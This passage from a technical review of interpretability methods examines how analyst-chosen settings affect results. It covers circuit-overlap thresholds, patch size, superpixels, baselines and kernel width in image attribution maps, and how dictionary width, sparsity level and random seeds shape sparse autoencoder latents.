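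Part of that variation comes from the tool and can be reduced. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and compared circuits with the same target number of edges. Their improved edge-scoring method produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. The variation in the exact effects, however, reflects how the model treats different inputs.

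Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every circuit's average pairwise Jaccard overlap over at least 100 bootstrap samples, along with the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of its error. They also recommend analyzing sensitivity to the tool's settings and stating plainly if a mechanism appears only under some of them. The strength of the intervention is also worth sweeping separately. When they corrupted prompts with random noise, the circuits in GPT-2 changed as the noise got stronger, and their overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2.

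They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In a graph with tens of thousands of edges, two circuits are very unlikely to overlap that much by chance, but small circuits can miss the threshold when only one or two edges change. Two circuits of 100 edges can differ in 11 edges and still overlap by 0.80. Two circuits of 10 edges pass if they differ in one edge (9/11, or 0.82) but fail if they differ in two (8/12, or 0.67). One of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found had only three edges, so replacing one reduces the overlap to 0.5. Reports should therefore give the circuit's size and the number of edges that changed along with the overlap.

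## Attribution maps: patch size, segments, samples and baselines

Most of the evidence on how settings affect attribution maps concerns four methods: occlusion, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Each computes a map from a classifier and an image in a few steps, using several values that the analyst chooses.

### Where each setting enters

Occlusion covers a square patch of the image with a plain colour, records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, then moves the patch and repeats. If $x$ is the image, $f$ the class probability and $\bar{x}^{(i)}$ the image with the patch centred at position $i$, the score at that position is

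$$a_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{(i)})$$

The analyst chooses the patch's size, colour and stride (how far the patch moves each time). On an image 224 pixels wide, a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 has 66 positions in each direction, so the classifier runs 4,356 times. The method then stretches the 66 × 66 grid of scores to the size of the image.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, using a segmentation algorithm and usually a number of segments chosen by the analyst. It then makes several hundred copies of the image, paints over a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It fits a linear model that uses which superpixels were visible to predict the class probability, and the model's coefficients form the map. The number of copies, the paint colour and the random seed affect the data used for the fit. The kernel width affects the fit itself by setting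 how much more weight a nearly intact copy gets than a heavily painted one.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_n)$$

$N$ is an approximation setting. The strength of the noise is not, because it decides how far from the original image the method looks.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, an image $x'$ that contains no information about the class. The method changes the baseline gradually into the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

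$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 50 or 100 steps approximates the integral. The number of steps affects only the accuracy of the approximation, while the baseline changes the quantity being approximated. For example, a toy classifier could take one pixel, with brightness $x$ from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and output $1 - x$, so that a darker pixel gives a higher output. The gradient is −1 everywhere. If the pixel is black, a black baseline gives it a score of (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0, a mid-grey baseline gives 0.5 and a white one gives 1. Each score is the correct rise in output between that baseline and the image, but the black baseline makes the pixel look irrelevant even though it fully determines the output.

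### The 2020 sweep

Bansal and colleagues took 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to the pixels. For each image, the researchers made a map at a method's default settings, changed one setting, made a second map, and measured how similar the two maps were.

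Their clearest demonstration uses two artificial images, each 224 pixels wide, of a tennis ball on a black background. The ball is 84 pixels across in one image and 19 in the other. They ran occlusion with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. For the large ball, the three smallest patches produced blank maps, because even a 29-pixel patch hides only about 15% of the ball and the classifier recognises the rest. For the small ball, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch covers a 19-pixel ball completely from 35 positions in each direction, so the map shows a block at least 35 pixels wide. The large ball's maps were blank because no single patch was necessary, which is also why the museum example had twelve zeros. But someone looking at a photograph does not know how large the decisive object is, and could easily take a blank map to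 mean that nothing in the picture mattered.

Changing the patch size by one pixel affected the localisation error more than the paper reports. The paper puts the effect at about 10% of the mean, but the supplementary table gives a spread of 0.093 around a mean of 0.352 for GoogLeNet and 0.118 around 0.465 for ResNet-50. These spreads are about ten percentage points, or a quarter of the mean.

A method's sensitivity to its settings also depends on the model. When SmoothGrad used as many as 800 noisy copies instead of 50, the average similarity (SSIM) of its maps to the default map was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, but 0.96 and 0.98 for their robust versions. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest image area it can blur to destroy the prediction. A larger blur radius made its maps noisier for ResNet-50 and smoother for the robust version. A default that works on one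 network therefore may not suit another.

Averaging over images hides most of the effect of LIME's random seed. Changing only the seed gave maps whose average SSIM with the originals was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. The Insertion score, which measures how quickly the class probability recovers as the highest-scoring pixels return to a blank image, varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.04 for a single image. If the images vary independently, averaging over 1,735 of them divides this by √1735, or about 42, which leaves about 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels tends to shift the scores of many images in the same direction, so averaging removes much less of its effect. This is probably why the effect of the number of superpixels was as much as 130.5 times that of the seed, a ratio that would be far smaller for one image.

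Bansal and colleagues also warn against smoothing. As they raised the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the map for the ordinary ResNet-50 became more like the plain gradient map of the robust one, with the average SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. Someone who saw only these two maps might conclude that the ordinary network was robust too. One reason to expect such an effect is that the average of the gradients over noisy images equals the gradient of the average output over those images. SmoothGrad with many copies therefore accurately describes a blurred version of the classifier rather than the one in use, and the blurred version may well behave more like a robust network.

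### Segments and samples

Later work tested which step matters most. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, combined different ways of segmenting, sampling, painting over and scoring into more than 300 pipelines, and ran them on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. They evaluated each map by hiding pixels twice, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and taking the difference in the remaining class probability. The averages below, in percent, are for pipelines that hid segments at random.

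| Copies of the image | LIME formula | SHAP formula | RISE formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

SHAP here is LIME's linear fit with a different weighting, and RISE averages the class probability over the copies in which a segment is visible. With 400 or more copies, the choice of formula changed the score by less than two points, although methods are usually named after their formula. With 50 copies, the two linear fits did badly. The images had about 49 segments, so each fit had to estimate 49 coefficients and a constant from 50 observations, with no extra observations to average out the noise. The choice of copies also mattered. When the sampler favoured copies with nearly everything or nearly nothing hidden, scores with 400 copies were only 9.0 to 17.3, depending on the formula.

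Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents by type and explained its decisions with LIME, using different ways of dividing up the page. They repeated each explanation with new randomly altered copies of the page and measured the rank correlation between runs. The correlation was 0.43 for Quickshift and 0.79 for SLIC, both standard superpixel algorithms, compared with 0.93 for boxes around the printed text and 0.98 for a plain grid of 16 cells. When they filled the space around the text boxes with finer grids, the correlation fell from 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 × 10 grid.

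The text boxes were the most faithful division, though not the most stable. Their Insertion score was 0.76, against 0.59 for the 16-cell grid and 0.08 for Quickshift. They were also better at exposing a fault in the classifier. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that gives away their type, and earlier studies had shown that networks exploit it. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. A SLIC segment tends to merge the small code with the blank paper around it, which dilutes the code's score. The comparison somewhat favours the text boxes, because it includes only documents in which LIME with text boxes had already ranked the code first. Even so, an auditor using the standard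 superpixels would have missed the shortcut in most of these cases.

### LIME's kernel width

LIME gives a copy less weight the more of it is hidden. In a common form, a copy with $m$ hidden parts has the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. If $\sigma$ is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the kernel has almost no effect, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows for tabular data. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a superpixel then gets a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher with the superpixel present.

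The museum report shows what happens at other widths. Removing sentence A or sentence B alone made no difference, and removing both lowered the log-probability of the answer by 2.89. Suppose that LIME hides each sentence on a coin toss and makes unlimited copies. After weighting, any given sentence is missing from a share $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$ of the copies. A's coefficient is the average damage from losing A, which is 2.89 whenever B is missing too and zero otherwise:

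$$\beta_A = \frac{2.89}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

LIME gives a score of 1.44 with a kernel width of 10, 0.78 with a width of 1 and 0.05 with a width of 0.5. The score approaches the coin-toss score of about 1.45 as the width grows and the leave-one-out score of zero as it shrinks. Every score in this continuous range is exact for its width. The analyst's choice of width therefore determines how damaged a document the score describes, and using more copies will not make the scores for different widths agree.

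Few analysts choose the width with that in mind. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, note that the version of LIME for tables uses a default of 0.75 without explanation, and that other values can change the result drastically. When they used a width of 0.1 to explain a wine classifier, every coefficient was zero. In the formula above, that width gives a copy with a single hidden part a weight of $e^{-100}$, so the fit has practically no data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports that, between the extremes, a coefficient can change sign as the width changes, so a feature that counted in favour of a prediction appears to count against it. The paper recommends large widths, but these give up some of the locality that is the point of a local explanation. In a test on toy data, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider kernels made repeated runs agree better but made the linear model fit the classifier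 less well near the original input.

### What counts as absent

Occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients all compare the real input with one in which something is missing, so the analyst has to choose how to represent what is missing. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) recount in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* that Sturmfels and colleagues discussed this choice for Integrated Gradients in 2020. They wanted the baseline to represent the absence of features and objected to using black merely because it is the default. Any region that matches the baseline tends to get a low score even when it is important, as the toy pixel did. In 2023, Mamalakis and colleagues, working on climate models, went further and advised choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question, since different baselines reveal different aspects of what a network has learned.

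*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows the size of the effect. It introduces SIG, a variant of integrated gradients that replaces the straight path from baseline to image. The paper scored SIG, the original method and another variant, GIG, on 500 ImageNet images with three baselines. Higher scores on DiffID, its faithfulness test, are better.

| Method | All zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
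|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| SIG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

SIG varies least, which the paper presents as an advantage. The table also shows that the choice of default baseline can determine which method ranks first. SIG beats the original by 0.189 with the all-zero baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy, and GIG comes first with the average colour. A paper that tested only the all-zero default would have reported a much bigger improvement than people who already use blurred baselines would get.

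Schlegel and Hänsch ran occlusion on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water looks dark. They tried five ways of filling the occluded patch. Filling it with the darkest value in the image produced maps in which mostly dry land mattered. This fill was meant to represent missing information, but it looks like water, so it changes the image a lot on land and little where there is already water. Filling the patch with the average value of land shifted the emphasis to water in many scenes, sometimes as evidence for the flood and sometimes against it. Shuffling the pixels inside the patch highlighted shorelines.

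They then removed regions in order of importance and measured how the flood prediction deteriorated. With the darkest-value maps, the overlap with the true flood stayed near 0.8 for a long time and collapsed only when the removal reached the water, which these maps had ranked last. Maps made with the average of land did well in scenes where they ranked water first, and in one group the overlap fell to about 0.3 after the top 30% of regions were removed. In the other scenes they did little better than the darkest-value maps. The test fills removed water with the average of land, which may favour maps made the same way.

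Patch size also mattered for the radar images. Smaller patches got smaller scores, because a patch 128 pixels wide covers a sixteenth of the image and one 8 pixels wide covers one part in 4,096. When a large patch covered a narrow river, the river and its banks shared one score. Superpixels that followed the shape of the river avoided much of this problem, so the algorithm that failed on scanned documents worked comparatively well on radar images.

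### A 2025 result that seems to disagree

LIME looked much steadier in a later test. In *MUPAX*, Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues (2025) proposed a new attribution method of the same name and varied the settings of five methods, including LIME. They kept the regions that a map marked as relevant, hid the rest of the picture, and measured how well a network could still tell cats from dogs. Their measure, macro F1, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.33 for one that calls every picture in a balanced set a cat. LIME scored 0.90 at its default settings, 0.88 with 100 copies instead of 500, 0.92 when it kept 15 superpixels instead of 5, and 0.82 when it also kept superpixels that counted against the prediction. They concluded that MUPAX and LIME were comparatively stable.

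This is compatible with the 2020 study, because the two measured different things. Bansal and colleagues compared the maps themselves and looked at how scores vary for a single image. Dentamaro and colleagues looked only at whether the surviving pixels were enough for a two-way choice across a whole test set. One map may keep a cat's ears and another its face, and the network can succeed with either. Dentamaro and colleagues also left the number of superpixels at 100 throughout, so they never varied the LIME setting that had mattered far more than the seed in 2020. When they did change the size of the units, in their own method, the score fell from 0.95 with 8-pixel blocks to 0.86 with 16-pixel blocks, which is closer to the 2020 result.

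The scores also give weaker support for "comparatively stable" than the conclusion suggests. LIME's scores varied by 0.10, almost as much as the 0.12 for Integrated Gradients, which the paper classes as unstable. MUPAX's varied most, from 0.71 to 0.95. A higher score also did not always mean a better explanation. With 15 superpixels, LIME kept most of the picture, including the background, which helps the network but makes the explanation less informative. Raising the number of steps in Integrated Gradients to 100 should make the map more accurate, yet it lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.59. Either the test measures something other than accuracy, or its results are noisy enough to move by 0.07. The paper reports only one value per setting, so readers cannot tell which.

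### Words, sentences and turns

With text, the analyst explicitly chooses the unit, such as tokens, sentences or documents, before computing any scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) formally defines an attribution method as taking a list of these units, called sources, along with the model, the prompt and the response, and returning one score for each source.

Few studies have varied the unit while keeping everything else the same. *Tokengeist* compared units using Llama-3.1-8B and 20 conversations, with 62 target passages from one benchmark and 60 from another. It gives each turn of the conversation the score of its strongest piece, whichever unit is scored, and then traces links between turns, so the final explanations have the same form and are easy to compare. For averaged attention, sentences improved the match with the annotated links by 0.16 on one benchmark and 0.13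 on the other (on an F1 scale from 0 to 1). Taking the strongest piece probably widens the gap, because one stray comma can then decide the score of a whole turn. For AttnTrace, which had done better with words, the gain on this measure was a modest 0.07 on the second benchmark. These are small samples from one model, but which unit did better depended on the method, so there is good reason not to expect one best unit for text.

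The method of combining scores for small units into scores for larger ones is another setting. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores into sentence scores, while *Tokengeist* gives each turn the highest score among its sentences. Suppose one sentence has ten tokens, one scoring 0.9 and the others zero, and a second has two tokens that score 0.3 each. Averaging gives 0.09 and 0.30, so the second sentence looks more important, but taking the maximum gives 0.9 and 0.3, so the first does. Methods that delete text can avoid this problem by deleting the whole sentence and measuring the effect directly.

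Analysts can also mix units. In an example from *CafGa*, a language model had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the right two sentences but could not show whether the model had noticed that tartare was the only dish. When the user split those sentences into phrases, the new scores confirmed that it had, and the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Part of such a rise may come from how fidelity is measured. The test plots the change in the answer against the percentage of words removed, so a unit that isolates the decisive phrase produces the same change with fewer words removed. Four machine-learning experts later compared explanations that used hand-chosen units with those from two automatic methods, and preferred the hand-chosen ones 64% of the time. The automatic methods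 also computed the scores differently, so the preference can't be attributed to the units alone.

### Should an explanation stay the same?

Whether an explanation should stay the same when a setting changes depends on the setting. Bansal and colleagues argue that an explanation should be "invariant to arbitrary hyperparameter choices". Telnoff and colleagues say that changing the segmentation "changes the explanation problem itself", so a different explanation is to be expected.

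It is reasonable to require that a map stay the same when the random seed changes, or when approximation settings such as the number of copies or integration steps change. But the map should change at least somewhat with patch size, superpixels and units of text. Covering 5 pixels of the large tennis ball leaves the prediction intact and covering most of the ball does not, so a tool that drew the same map for both experiments would be wrong for one of them.

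The complaint that settings are arbitrary is strongest for the baseline, fill colour, kernel width and noise strength. Each of them changes the question being asked, as a granularity parameter does, but hardly anyone picks a kernel width of 0.75 to answer a particular question. A reasonable rule is that the analyst should be able to put the question into words, for example "which parts of this radar image would change the flood map if they looked like ordinary land?" If two baselines seem equally suited to the purpose, the difference between their maps is uncertainty about the explanation, and the reader should see both maps.

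Even when a setting affects what a map is used to test, a small change in the setting should make only a small difference. Maps made with 53-pixel and 54-pixel patches test nearly the same thing, so a jump in results between them needs another explanation. In the 2020 study, the jump came mostly from the localisation test, since the maps hardly changed.

Finer units need more samples, so some of the difference between a coarse map and a fine one may be noise in the fine one. To find out how much, the analyst can increase the number of samples at each grid size until repeated runs agree, and then compare the maps.

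## Sparse autoencoders: dictionary size and sparsity

Changing the dictionary size or sparsity level of an SAE means training a new dictionary from scratch, whereas an analyst can rerun occlusion with a new patch size in minutes. Many people therefore download a dictionary that somebody else has trained and accept its settings, which determine the latents they can examine.

### Where the two settings enter

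The encoder turns an activation $h$ into coefficients $z$, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If the dictionary has $m$ latents, $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows and $D$ has $m$ columns. Each row computes one latent's coefficient, and the matching column holds the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The analyst therefore has to fix the dictionary size before training. Activations in GPT-2 Small have 768 numbers, so the two matrices for a dictionary of 98,304 latents have about 151 million parameters, more than the 117 million in the model itself.

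Depending on the type of SAE, either the function $\sigma$ or the training loss controls L0. A ReLU SAE, the standard type, sets negative coefficients to zero and relies on the sparsity penalty to push more of them to zero, so the analyst picks $\lambda$ and measures L0 after training. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each token and discards the rest, which sets L0 directly. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. With $k = 32$ and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 largest coefficients across the batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a comma. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and, like ReLU, controls L0 only indirectly, through a penalty.

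### What a larger dictionary adds

Researchers initially hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the "true features" of a model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no entry is a combination of simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Five of the eight show the trend:

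| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

All eight SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, so L0 could vary, and it rose by a quarter over the series. Nearly all of that rise came below 3,072 latents. The SAEs with 3,072 and 49,152 latents have the same L0, but the error falls from 1.89 to 1.21 between them, so width must account for that part of the improvement.

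The lower error could mean that the larger SAE holds information the smaller one lacks, or that it describes the same information more precisely. SAE stitching separates these possibilities by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The smaller SAE's error falls if a latent carries new information and rises if the smaller SAE already has an equivalent, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice. For example, if both SAEs have a latent for French text with a coefficient of 1 on some French token, the two add up to 2 after the transfer, and a perfect reconstruction becomes wrong by 1.

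Trying every combination would have taken too much computation, so Leask and colleagues divided the larger SAE's latents into two groups by cosine similarity. They classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. They added the novel latents one at a time. They linked each reconstruction latent to similar latents in the smaller SAE and swapped each linked group as a whole, which avoided the double counting. Repeating these two steps took them gradually from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one, and the error fell on average at each step.

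The SAE with 1,536 latents contains 657 that are novel relative to the smallest SAE, and adding them to the smallest SAE cuts its error by almost 10%. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On text where this latent is active, the smallest SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. The smallest SAE seems unable to represent the phrase well.

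The figure of 657 depends on the chosen cut-off of 0.7. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, based on exploratory analysis. The contrast between retraining an SAE and changing its width is more robust, because the same cut-off applies to both. In GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a close match in the other dictionary, but only 57% of the 1,536 latents had one in the dictionary half as large, so most of the mismatch comes from the change in width.

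### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues use an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes to illustrate the problem with atomicity. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would describe the same square with only one.

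The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent SAE. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, the six-latent SAE represents a blue square with two coefficients of 1, so its penalty is proportional to 2. The nine-latent SAE uses a single "blue square" latent, which points halfway between the two directions and needs a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the nine-latent SAE has no latent for blue alone. An analyst looking for one would find three latents that each combine blue with a shape.

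Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are compounds of this kind by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE learned 2,304 meta-latents from the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents that included sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R.

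Using the descriptions of the meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. This resemblance is better evidence that they aren't an artefact, because that SAE was trained on the model's activations without using the larger dictionary.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its own width and sparsity also have to be chosen. With two active meta-latents instead of four, it would presumably split the Einstein latent into fewer pieces. The experiment shows that latents can be split into meaningful pieces, but the number of pieces depends on the settings.

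Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they recommend trying several widths on the task at hand. Their results from classifiers that read a single latent support this, since accuracy depended on dictionary size in a complicated way that differed among the eight datasets. Reconstruction error may not reveal the best width. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against the board. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured the board better than those with 4,096, although the usual scores that need no labels did not distinguish them.

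### Splitting, absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

The "bank" latent split when the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an early example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary characters. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because the analyst can group the three latents to recover the original.

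Some splitting may arise because a feature spans more than one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study features such as the months of the year, which the language model Mistral-7B arranges in a ring. They prove that if an SAE is limited to using fewer latents at a time than the feature has dimensions, the total number of latents it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

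For example, an SAE with one active latent at a time needs 32 evenly spaced directions to reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 with an error of at most 0.1, and 315 for an error of at most 0.01. With two active latents at a time, three directions at 120 degrees to each other reconstruct every point exactly. Raising L0 can therefore remove the need to split the circle among many latents.

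It doesn't remove the incentive. A point midway between two of the three directions needs a coefficient of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2, whereas a dedicated latent pointing straight at it would have a penalty of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the standard penalty favours such extra directions in general, though their proof doesn't cover TopK. In Mistral-7B they identified 77 latents that respond to the names of months, and even the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the activation. Their method, which replaces single directions with small groups, reduced absorption in GPT-2 but made reconstruction somewhat worse.

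Absorption does more damage than splitting because it leaves gaps in a latent that are hard to notice. Suppose an SAE has one latent for animals and another for dogs. Every dog is an animal, so training can build the animal direction into the dog latent and leave the animal latent off whenever a dog appears. As with the blue square, this lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41 without harming the reconstruction. The animal latent now responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. An analyst who reads the passages where it is most active will label it "animals" and see no sign of the exception.

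Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address this by learning several dictionary sizes at once. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The training loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first $s$ latents, for a series of sizes $S$:

$$\sum_{s \in S} \Big\| h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{s} z_i d_i \Big\|_2^2$$

With sizes of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000, for example, the first 2,000 latents must produce a decent reconstruction on their own. If the animal latent is among them and the dog latent is number 20,000, switching off the animal latent for dogs would make the smallest reconstruction worse, because it can't use the dog latent. General concepts therefore tend to stay intact in the early latents, and later ones add detail. One training run gives the analyst several levels of detail, but the list of sizes is another setting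 to choose.

Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every type of SAE except Matryoshka. However, Matryoshka SAEs rank only in the middle on reconstruction at a given sparsity, and they can fail when the features have no hierarchy. On synthetic data from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in which all 3,200 features were equally common and none was more general than another, Shi and colleagues report that TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka 0.03%. Language surely has more hierarchy than this data, but nobody knows whether that hierarchy suits the nested dictionary sizes an analyst chooses.

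### Agreement between seeds

A canonical list would also have to be unique, and the simplest test of that is to train the SAE again with a different random seed. Published estimates of how many latents reappear vary widely:

| Work | Model and dictionary | Latents that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, sparsity penalty | 94% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents | 75% on average |
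| *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 30% |

The settings probably explain much of the spread. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The order of the table fits both this result and the drop in agreement as dictionary size grows. The models differ too, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

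An average also hides how uneven the agreement is. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed and counted, for each latent in one reference SAE, how many of the other 95 contained a close match. Many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. A 75% average therefore doesn't mean that each latent has about a 75% chance of reappearing.

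The unstable latents matter less to the SAE's reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to make up for the difference in activity. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, because many unstable latents respond to fragments of words. Given only a latent's description, GPT-5 classified it as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

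As a group, however, unstable latents occupy roughly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. That part has fewer effective dimensions than the part the stable latents occupy. Different runs can cover it with different sets of directions, so individual latents need not match. The ring of months shows how this could happen in a language model. Three directions 120 degrees apart work equally well after any rotation, and the seed may decide which rotation the SAE learns.

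Before resting a claim on one latent, an analyst can do a few extra training runs to see whether the latent reappears. If it doesn't, the claim may still hold for the region of activation space that the latent shares with its neighbours. Another option is to build a dictionary from the stable latents. The same study pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting SAE, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This is encouraging for small models, but it multiplies the training compute by the number of runs.

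### The argument for a correct L0

Papers that compare SAEs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and fewer active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it lower corrupts nearly every latent.

The first demonstration uses five perpendicular artificial features. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average, and feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a small component of feature 0. When feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, this component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French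 poetry might similarly acquire a small component of "not Harry Potter".

A small case from the paper's proof shows why this happens. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature B on another 40%, always with strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, so the average squared error over all inputs is 0.4. A latent that mixes A and B in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4 has an error of 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, which lowers the average to 0.15. Training minimises error, so it favours the mixed latent.

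The general proof holds for other numbers too. Tilting a latent slightly towards a feature that the SAE has no room for reduces the error in proportion to the tilt. On inputs where the tilt increases the error, the increase is proportional only to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the total error, so when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

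The larger toy model has 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at the same sparsity would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

Too high an L0 also led to mixing, but it affected fewer latents. Many were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas all were affected at 5. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully did. If L0 has to change during training, it is safer to start high.

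In a real model there are no known features to compare with, so the analyst needs an indirect sign of mixing. An early version of the paper used a decoder-projection score. It projects ordinary activations onto every latent's direction, ranks the projections by size and reads off the $n$th, with $n$ set to about half the dictionary size. A latent that contains pieces of many features will overlap with almost any activation, so mixing raises the score. The version published at the ICML conference in 2026 uses the average similarity between pairs of latents:

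$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If two latents should be perpendicular but each contains 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so this score also rises with mixing. In the 50-feature toy model, both scores are lowest at the true L0 of 11.

The paper then reports results for SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models the pairwise score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using only a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, performed best at about the same L0. Most public SAEs on the website Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this standard.

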